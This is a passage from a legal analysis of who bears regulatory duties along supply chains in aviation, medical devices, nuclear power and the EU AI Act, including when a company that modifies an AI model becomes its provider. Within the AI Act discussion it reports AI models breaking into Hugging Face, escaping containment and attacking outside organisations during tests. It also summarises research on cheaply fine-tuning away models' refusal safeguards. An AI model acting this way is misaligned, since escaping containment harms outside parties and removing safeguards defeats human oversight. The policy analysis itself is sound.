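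The manufacturer must show that the device meets the legal requirements, keep the technical documentation, monitor the device after sale and correct or recall it if necessary. For riskier devices, an independent certification company called a *notified body* must check the evidence before the device is sold. The manufacturer must also have enough insurance or other funds to cover potential claims. A company that only puts its brand on someone else's device can't meet these duties without the design records, so it needs a contract that gives it access to them.

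Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mostly to check labels and paperwork and to pass on complaints. But Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) makes them, or anybody else, take on the manufacturer's obligations in any of three situations:

- They sell the device under their own name. There is an exception if a distributor or importer agrees with the manufacturer that the label will identify the manufacturer, who remains responsible.
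- They change the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market or in use.
- They modify such a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the law.

The second situation can arise even if nobody changes the product. Suppose a manufacturer sells software for displaying X-rays, and a distributor starts advertising it as a tool for detecting tumours. The code is the same, but doctors will now rely on it for something the manufacturer never tested. The distributor is responsible for the new use. A rule based only on technical changes, such as how much further training a model had received, would not cover this case.

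According to guidance from the MDCG (2018), a group of national device regulators, the new manufacturer must register as a manufacturer, apply for the appropriate assessment of the device and take over the identification codes that let authorities trace it. It cannot rely on someone else having done this for the original version.

BSI, a certification company, explains that importers and distributors can relabel or repackage a device without becoming its manufacturer if they meet certain conditions. For example, a distributor might translate the instructions into Polish or put the device in a box of a different size, but it must have a certified quality system for this work. A person who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose does not become the manufacturer either.

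Under the medical device rules, a company that modifies a device in a way that may affect compliance takes on a manufacturer's obligations for the whole altered product. This avoids the main difficulty of aviation's supplemental type certificate, which is separating the modification from the rest of the aircraft. The disadvantage is that the company may know little about the parts it didn't change, whereas in aviation the original design holder remains responsible for those parts.

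### The representative of a foreign manufacturer

A manufacturer outside the EU can sell devices in the EU only if it appoints an *authorised representative* based there. The representative checks that the manufacturer has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for the authorities, forwards complaints and cooperates with regulators. The manufacturer can't delegate its main duties, such as designing a safe device and keeping the technical documentation up to date, to the representative.

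The representative can still be liable to injured people. Under Article 11(5), if a foreign manufacturer has not met its general obligations and the device is defective, the representative is jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer, on the same basis. A patient can therefore claim full compensation from the representative instead of pursuing the manufacturer abroad, or claim it all from the manufacturer, and the two then settle the division between themselves.

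The rule also gives the representative a reason to find out whether its client is complying with the law. If the manufacturer is not, the representative must end the appointment and inform the authorities. Ending the appointment can cut off the manufacturer's access to the market until somebody else agrees to represent it, although the representative has no power to redesign the device. How much the rule helps patients depends on the representative's assets. A small consultancy may check documents well but be unable to pay a large claim.

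### Nuclear power: the operator and nobody else

Nuclear law places two kinds of responsibility on the company that runs a power plant. The first is the duty to operate it safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, gives "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety to whoever holds the licence. In the US, the operator holds the licence and can't transfer it without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

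The second is liability after an accident. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members include France, Germany and the UK, makes the operator liable for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. With narrow exceptions, nobody else is liable to the victims, a rule lawyers call *channelling*. If a supplier's defective valve causes an accident, people living nearby can claim only from the operator. The operator can then recover the money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

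In return for this strict liability, the convention lets member states cap what the operator has to pay. Under amendments that took effect in 2022, the cap for an ordinary power plant must be at least €700 million per accident. The operator must have insurance or another guarantee to cover its liability.

The convention's explanatory memorandum gives two main reasons for channelling. First, it spares victims a long legal fight over which of the many companies involved in building and running a plant was to blame. Second, if every supplier could be liable for a nuclear accident, each would need insurance, and insurers had only a limited amount of cover to offer. It made more sense to put all of that cover behind one company. American suppliers also had an interest in channelling, because they wanted to sell reactors in Europe without risking bankruptcy over an accident at a plant they no longer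 controlled.

Japan, which is not a member of the Paris Convention, has a similar national law. Under that law, the operator of the Fukushima plant, TEPCO, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the 2011 accident. Thousands of people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only TEPCO could be liable.

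### The American alternative

The US reached a similar financial result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can still sue a supplier, and state law largely determines whether the supplier is liable. But the operator's insurance arrangements cover anyone who may be liable for the accident, including the supplier, which lawyers call *economic channelling*.

Each operator of a large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance per site. If that doesn't cover the damage, all the operators in the country contribute up to about $158 million for each of their reactors. Together the two layers provide around $16 billion, far more than the Paris Convention's minimum. The Act limits total liability to this amount, and Congress has committed to consider further measures if an accident costs more.

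The American system lets a court examine a supplier's conduct in public, but it makes litigation more complicated. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The plant's owner separately sued the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, over its own losses, alleging that the supplier had known about a similar valve failure at another plant and had not given adequate warning. The companies settled in 1983, after the trial had brought out evidence about what the supplier had known.

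### Does channelling make suppliers careless?

The usual criticism of channelling is that it protects suppliers from the consequences of their own mistakes. Michael Faure and Tom Vanden Borre, who study the economics of liability law, are among those who make it. A reactor designer may be able to prevent an accident more cheaply than anybody else, and the threat of having to pay would encourage it to do so. The Paris Convention removes most of this threat, and the Price-Anderson Act weakens it because the supplier can lose a lawsuit without paying the damages.

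Defenders reply that the operator can provide the incentive instead, because it will have to pay and so has reason to choose careful suppliers, inspect their work and demand contracts that make them share the cost. Regulators can also impose duties on suppliers directly. In the US, a company that supplies a basic safety component must notify the NRC within two days after a director or responsible officer learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.

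The San Onofre plant in California is a useful test of this reply. Its operator, Southern California Edison, bought new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In 2012, less than two years after the installation, a tube leaked a small amount of radioactive gas, though nobody was hurt. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and Edison closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC cited Edison for a violation because the licence holder is responsible for checking its supplier's design. It also sent Mitsubishi a notice of nonconformance. Edison and its co-owners then sought about $7.6 billion from Mitsubishi, but in 2017 arbitrators awarded them $125 million because the contract limited Mitsubishi's liability.

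The contract did make the supplier pay, but only a tiny fraction of the losses the owners claimed. The case concerned the owners' losses and not harm to neighbours, though the same bargaining problem would arise with both. Few companies can build a reactor, so those that can are in a strong position to insist on a limit on their liability. The operator also has little reason to bargain over damage above its own liability cap, since it won't have to pay for that damage.

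India's 2010 nuclear liability law, passed with the Bhopal chemical disaster in mind, let an operator recover compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment caused an accident. Westinghouse and General Electric built no reactors in India under this law, and in December 2025 Parliament replaced it with one that doesn't include this right. This is good evidence that suppliers take liability seriously and may prefer to stay out of a market where they can't insure or limit their liability. We can't tell from it whether liability would have made their reactors safer.

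Channelling seems a reasonable way to compensate victims quickly but a poor way to make suppliers careful. It needs to be combined with direct duties on suppliers, such as the NRC's reporting rule.

### Who holds the duties, and who answers for a change

| | Who is the main duty-holder? | Maker, seller or user? | Who answers after a modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The holders of the type and production certificates, and the operator | Designer, maker and user, each for its own part | The holder of the supplemental certificate for the change and the areas it affects, and the original holder for the rest |
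| Medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer | The seller under its own name, who may also be the maker | Whoever changes the purpose, or makes a change that may affect compliance |
| Nuclear plants | The licensed operator | The user | The operator, even if a contractor did the work |

US nuclear rules let a plant's operator make many changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator needs approval if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or make a new kind of accident possible. Either way, the NRC knows to ask the operator about the result.

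These three approaches would assign responsibility differently in the earlier example, where company A trains a model, B releases it, C hosts it, D trains it further and hospital E uses D's version. Under a rule like the one for aircraft, D would answer for its further training, and A or B for the original model. This seems fair, but it depends on knowing which areas a change affects. An engineer can often show that a new galley has no effect on an aircraft's wings, but further training can alter parameters throughout a model. For example, training a model to write better medical notes may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. D would therefore probably have to test the whole model again, even if it were legally responsible only for the change.

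Under the device rule, D would become responsible for the entire version it sells, and the hospital and the regulator would know whom to contact. But D would need records and help from A, and if A had only published the weights, D would have no contract requiring A to provide them. The EU AI Act also has a test for when a modifier becomes a provider, though that test depends more on the amount of further training than on the change in purpose.

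A rule modelled on nuclear power would mistakenly make the hospital responsible. Nuclear operators are few, they have their own engineers, and regulators approve them before they start. A hospital that buys an AI service usually can't inspect or repair the model. The host, C, is closer to a nuclear operator because it runs the model on its own computers and can shut it down. It is therefore sensible to hold C responsible for securing the weights and stopping a dangerous service, even if C isn't the right party to explain how the model was trained.

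## The EU AI Act: whoever places the model on the market under its own name

The EU's AI Act follows the pattern of its medical device law, in which the company that sells a product under its own name is responsible for it. The Act calls this company the *provider*. Providers of AI systems and providers of the general-purpose models inside them have different duties, and the model duties are the relevant ones for a company that releases a frontier model. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them.

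### The definition, piece by piece

The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text of Article 3(3) in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Without the words that concern only AI systems, the article defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark ...".

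The provider can be a company, an individual, a public authority or any "other body", so a government laboratory or a university that releases a model can qualify.

The person must develop the model or have it developed, so the Act can bind a company that has trained nothing. If a bank pays a specialist firm to train a model and then releases it as the bank's own, the bank is the provider, even if none of its staff know how the model was trained. In the earlier example, company A trained the model and its parent company, B, released it under B's name. As long as A did the work for B, B is the provider and A isn't.

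Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to do this, including offering downloads, selling access through a cloud service and building the model into a phone app. A company can't avoid the duties by giving the model away, because the definition also covers free supply.

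Finally, the model must carry the provider's own name or trademark. The name helps the AI Office work out whom to contact, but it doesn't by itself make a company the provider. Suppose a software company licenses a model that is already on the European market and sells access to it under a new name. The company hasn't developed the model or had it developed, so on the wording of Article 3(3) it isn't the model's provider, though it may be the provider of an AI system that contains the model. Medical device law would treat a company that relabelled a heart monitor as the manufacturer, unless the label still identified the original manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not for models.

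The definition also works badly when somebody sells a finished model. Suppose A had trained the model on its own initiative and sold it, unreleased, to an unrelated company, which then put it on the market under its own name. A developed the model but didn't release it, and the buyer didn't, in the ordinary sense, have it developed. If the sale took place in the EU, one could argue that A had already placed the model on the market by supplying it to the buyer. If it took place elsewhere, a court would probably stretch the words "has developed" to cover the buyer, since otherwise the model would have no provider.

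In the earlier example, company F bought the model after its release. A model can be placed on the market only once, and F didn't do it. Medicines law has a procedure for transferring an authorisation to a buyer on a fixed date, but the AI Act has none for transferring the role of provider. B therefore probably remains responsible for keeping the documentation up to date, even though it has sold the model and perhaps the records as well.

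### What the provider has to do

The duties depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. They come mainly from Articles 53 to 55, and the European Commission summarises them in its FAQ on the guidelines.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
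|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build the model into AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

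Under the AI Act, the provider must give companies that build on its model a description of what the model is for, how to integrate it and what kind of data it was trained on, without waiting for them to ask. This partly solves a problem that arose with medical devices, where a company that puts its brand on somebody else's product needs a contract to get the design records. The description contains much less than the full technical file, which only the authorities can demand.

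Providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out red teaming. They must assess risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so a provider that uses an outside host must ensure the host's data centres are secure.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A's model, at 3×10²⁶, is at thirty times the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if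 the model is just as capable as those above it or has a comparable impact.

A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, is only an indication of whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission, a model that used ten times as much but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) argues that a test based on computing power could catch both too many models and too few. As models grow, more of them will cross the threshold, and the AI Office may struggle to supervise them all. Meanwhile, a company can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the computing power used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. The student may then be dangerous but fall below the threshold. The Commission can deal with this by designating the student, but only if it notices the model.

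### The limits of the open-source exemption

An open-source model is exempt from some of the duties only if anyone may use, modify and redistribute it, if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, and if the company doesn't charge for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with public weights still doesn't qualify if its licence restricts use once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for instance, requires the very largest companies to ask for separate permission.

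A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, however permissive its licence. If B released the weights of the 3×10²⁶ FLOP model for anyone to download, it would have the same legal duties as if it had kept them secret. Some of those duties might be harder to perform, because B couldn't see who was running the copies or what they were doing with them.

### The representative of a foreign provider

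Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. As Slaughter and May point out, the role involves more than passing on correspondence, and a company that takes it on needs staff who can do the checking.

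The representative still has less at stake than its counterpart in device law, who can be liable to injured patients together with the manufacturer. The AI Act has no such rule, and its fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider. Unlike the holder of a marketing authorisation for a medicine, the provider doesn't need a company in the EU. If a foreign provider ignores the AI Office, a diligent representative can resign and hand over the documents, but it can't change the model and doesn't have to pay the provider's fine.

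Nobody else in the chain fills this gap, because the Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, not models. A cloud company like C, which brings a foreign model to European customers and runs it for them, therefore has no duties to the AI Office as the model's importer or distributor.

### Four hard cases in the Commission's guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

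The guidelines confirm that a company that commissions a model from another company and then releases it is the provider, which follows directly from the definition.

The provider is harder to identify when a consortium builds the model, with several universities and companies each contributing data, researchers or computing time. According to the guidelines, the provider is then usually the project's coordinator, but it can also be the consortium itself, depending on the circumstances. The AI company Hugging Face was the main organiser of BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in 2021 and 2022 on a French public supercomputer. If BLOOM were released today, the AI Office would probably first consider whether Hugging Face was the provider.

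EU law on clinical trials is clearer about this situation. Each co-sponsor of a trial has all the sponsor's duties unless the co-sponsors divide them in a written contract. Responsibility is therefore clear even if the partners never agree on a division, whereas a consortium that trains a model might not learn who its provider is until the AI Office makes contact.

If a company uploads its model to a repository that another company runs, the uploader is the provider. This seems right, because the company running the repository hasn't developed the model or put its name on it. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known repository, hosts models from a huge number of people. If it became the provider of them all, it would have to check every file or close the repository.

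A developer can be the provider of a model under the Act even if it doesn't want the model in Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a company that supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The original company is normally the model's provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer. But if it has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the exclusion has to cover products intended for the EU market as well as the model on its own.

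Whether a developer remains the provider can depend on the wording of its licence. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model doesn't apply in the EU and forbids use there, which looks like a clear exclusion. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights from companies based in the EU but allows Europeans to use products that contain the model. Meta would therefore probably remain the provider if an American company sold such a product in Europe.

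Without the rule, nobody would be responsible for a model that reached Europeans against its developer's wishes, and regulators can at least act against the company that brought it there. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), since that company has neither developed the model nor had it developed. The company may also be unable to comply. If the model poses systemic risk, a small app maker would have to test it for dangerous abilities and document how somebody else trained it. A well-advised app maker would choose a different model, which may be what the Commission wants.

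A company that trains a model further can also become a provider, generally if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

### Models that the company never releases

In the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that the model with the "broadest confirmed role" was a research model for internal use only (quoted in Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026). Whether OpenAI owed any duties for this model under the AI Act depends on whether a company can place a model on the market without releasing it.

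The argument that it can't is based on the articles of the Act. To be the provider of a model, a company must place it on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use. A company that puts an AI *system* into service for its own use in the EU also counts as a provider, but the legislators didn't extend this to models. Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exclusion probably puts the break-in outside the Act's rules on reporting incidents.

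The argument that the duties can cover models used only in-house starts with recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, the duties for models should not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply to other internal uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model accordingly counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume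 that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

As she points out, this question matters because AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. Suppose a lab has an unreleased model that writes most of the code for its public chatbot and helps train the chatbot's successor. The model is arguably essential to a service the lab sells to Europeans, and it may be more dangerous than anything the lab has released. If the duties began only on release, the AI Office would have no say over the model while the lab relied on it most.

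However, recitals aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has held that they can't be used to contradict the articles. The broad reading therefore has to be defensible as an interpretation of "placing on the market". A court would have to accept that a company can supply a model on the European market by using it on its own computers in California, which stretches the meaning of "supply".

The Act might also apply through an exception to Article 2(8), which brings "testing in real world conditions" back within its scope. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, in order to collect data. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the real world, but it doesn't fit this definition well because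 OpenAI didn't intend to try out its model there. Still, it would be odd if a company had fewer duties because its containment failed than if it had let the model out deliberately.

The broad reading seems fairly strong for a model that already does routine work behind a commercial service, and weak for one that the company is only testing. The internal-only model in the July incident looks closer to the second. This uncertainty wouldn't arise in medicines law, because a sponsor's duties begin with the first planned trial in people.

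The Commission may not need to settle the question to act against OpenAI. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released and available in Europe. Its provider therefore already had to secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including later development by the same company. The AI Office can ask OpenAI whether the internal-only model came from the same training run as a released one. If it did, the office could argue that the two are versions of a single model.

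Even then, OpenAI had a legal duty to report the break-in only if it was a "serious incident". Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it results in something such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software platform doesn't obviously qualify, unless, for example, it exposed people's personal data.

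### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

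The Commission can also take a model off the market. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The size of a fine could depend on which company in a group is the provider. Medicines law lets the Commission penalise a parent company that had a decisive influence over the authorisation holder, but the AI Act's article on these fines refers only to the provider's own turnover. If B set up a small subsidiary to release models under the subsidiary's name, B's lawyers could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. I expect the Commission would resist this, since EU competition law routinely takes the entire group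 into account.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed other parts of the Act. It kept the definitions of provider and placing on the market, along with the exclusion for research and testing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the postponement of the duties for high-risk AI systems as one of the main changes. The delay is 16 months for systems with certain sensitive uses and 12 months for those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the regulation also adds two prohibited practices from 2 December 2026, both concerning AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The postponement may help a company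 that sells AI systems to hospitals, but it doesn't affect B's duties for the model.

The AI Office began using its new powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

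OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests of its own. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews article, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Office's requests to the leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. A company would have to answer it mainly by describing what it does before release, the period that Article 2(8) appears to exclude.

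By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then rely on the duty to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and the companies would probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing.

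*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission would also have to address the timing of the attack on Hugging Face, which took place in July, a few weeks before its power to fine began. If it fines either company, that company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would then have their first opportunity to rule on how far a provider's duties extend to models it hasn't released.

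## The EU AI Act: when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that further trains someone else's model may become the provider of the result under the AI Act. Under Recital 97, a modified model can count as a new one, but no article of the Act specifies how large the change has to be. The European Commission tried to settle this in its guidelines of July 2025. In its view, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk.

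A modifier can't easily tell in advance what will count as significant, so the Commission added an indicator that can be calculated. A modifier generally becomes the provider if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### Calculating the one-third line

In the earlier example, company A trained its model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, a third of which is 10²⁶. D's further training took only 4×10²⁵ FLOP, so D doesn't become a provider. B is still the provider of the original model, but nobody is the provider of D's version as a separate model.

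Cursor would exceed the threshold for becoming a provider. By its own account, it supplied about three quarters of the computing power for Composer 2, roughly three times what Moonshot used for the base model. If a coding model like Composer 2 is general enough to fall under the Act, Cursor is its provider in the EU.

Many modifiers don't know how much computing power training the original model took, because the company that trained it hasn't told them. If they can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines replace it with a threshold, which is the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk or the Commission's own indicative 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The modifier becomes the provider if it uses more than a third of that threshold.

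| What the modifier knows | The line, in FLOP | Is D's 4×10²⁵ above it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Original figure unknown, model has systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ | Yes, by a factor of 12 |
| Original figure unknown, model has no systemic risk | About 3.3×10²² | Yes, but A's model isn't in this group |

D's legal position therefore depends on whether it can find out or estimate A's figure, even though D's own training is the same either way. This gives D a good reason to estimate the figure, for instance from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent.

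The fallback for models with systemic risk also depends on a threshold that may change. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, but that it had not committed to this. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the fallback would rise to about 3.3×10²⁵, and D would still be just above it.

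The Commission made the threshold relative because a fixed one would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training on the same additional data takes more computing power if the model is large.

This is a reasonable measure of how much someone has changed a model, but a weaker measure of danger. D could use 10²⁶ FLOP without crossing the threshold, even though a model trained from scratch with a tenth of that is presumed to pose systemic risk.

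The rules also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5×10²⁴. The total, including the original training, is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the company has added slightly less than a third of the original amount, so the indicator doesn't make it the provider, and the original company's model is still below the threshold. Nobody has the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model or decides that the change was significant despite the indicator.

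It isn't clear how readily the Commission would depart from the one-third indicator. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed that figure. The guidelines are more carefully worded and call the figure indicative, but the AI Office would find it awkward to fine a company that had relied on the FAQ.

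### What the modifier has to do

Under recital 109, the duties of a modifier above the threshold are limited to its modification. It can add a description of its changes to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used itself. Cursor would have to summarise its own training data but not Moonshot's. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

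The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models. The Commission's justification is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive training by someone else will change the risks.

It's hard to see how a modifier could limit these duties to the modification. The guidelines explain this limit only for documentation, copyright and the training summary. A company can document its own data separately, but it can't test a model's ability to help with a cyberattack without testing the whole model. The holder of a supplemental type certificate for an aircraft has an easier task, since many changes to an aircraft affect only part of it.

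It can be unclear who modified a model. Many companies run the training themselves on data that customers upload through an online service, so the customers never receive the weights. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If D had used such a service run by B, the Commission might treat the result as B's own work. A later FAQ from the AI Office also takes control into account, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

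### Why the original company never makes a new model

The one-third threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick notes that the final guidelines are explicit about this, while a draft was less clear. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if someone else does the work on the provider's behalf. B could therefore have A double the original computing power, and the result would still legally be the same model.

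This is less lenient than it may look because B already has a provider's duties. It must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, so calling the result a new model would mostly add paperwork. The threshold is meant for deciding when a company without such duties should acquire them.

The rule does give older companies one advantage. The August 2027 deadline for models on the market before August 2025 covers a model's entire life, so a provider that keeps training an old model can apparently use that deadline for the new versions. A company that became a provider by modifying the same model in 2026 would have no grace period.

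### Cheap changes with large effects

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly for the future. It had commercial reasons for setting the threshold high. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own models.

But a modifier may need very little computing power to make a model more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews several experiments that show this. Researchers have undone the training that makes models refuse harmful requests, at low cost and with little loss of ability. One team did it covertly through OpenAI's service for customising GPT-4. Another found that training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

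Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others of techniques applied after the main training. Most of these techniques improved test results more than five times the training compute would have, and many improved them more than twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold.

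Distillation, the training of a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, causes a related problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics. Under the guidelines, a company training a student model must count the computing power used to generate such examples if they aren't public, but only when working out whether the model poses systemic risk. The stronger model's training doesn't count, so the student can become much more capable while its official computing total hardly increases.

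The one-third threshold is therefore a poor test of whether a modification has increased risk. It is better at identifying companies that have done so much training of their own that only they could document it.

### Should the law regulate more modifiers?

Williams and colleagues call a company that modifies someone else's model a *downstream developer*, and the company that trained it an *upstream developer*. They also use *downstream developer* for companies that only add tools or prompts, so the term is wider than "modifier". They compare three approaches.

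The first option is to regulate downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against a company that strips out safeguards, instead of asking the original developer to act. But there are many downstream developers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many modified from others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market or lead them to ignore the law, and regulators would struggle to check every developer. Some developers would be unable to comply because they know little about how the original model was trained.

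Another approach is to make the upstream developer deal with the risk. The law could require it to consider likely modifications in its safety tests, check who its customers are, and monitor or restrict what they do to the model. This is feasible if the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its host, but largely impractical once anyone can download them. Such duties also give developers a reason to forbid modifications altogether or to keep their customers under close surveillance.

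Governments could instead pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits. This costs companies least, but victims may find it hard to prove which company was careless, and lawsuits come only after the harm.

Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers for now, with direct rules for some downstream developers if evidence of harm accumulates. They suggest a test for those rules that depends mainly on risk. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and would cover anyone who knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to think the modified model might be unacceptably dangerous. Heavy use of computing power would be one possible warning sign. These developers would have to register and show that they hadn't raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with the added risk.

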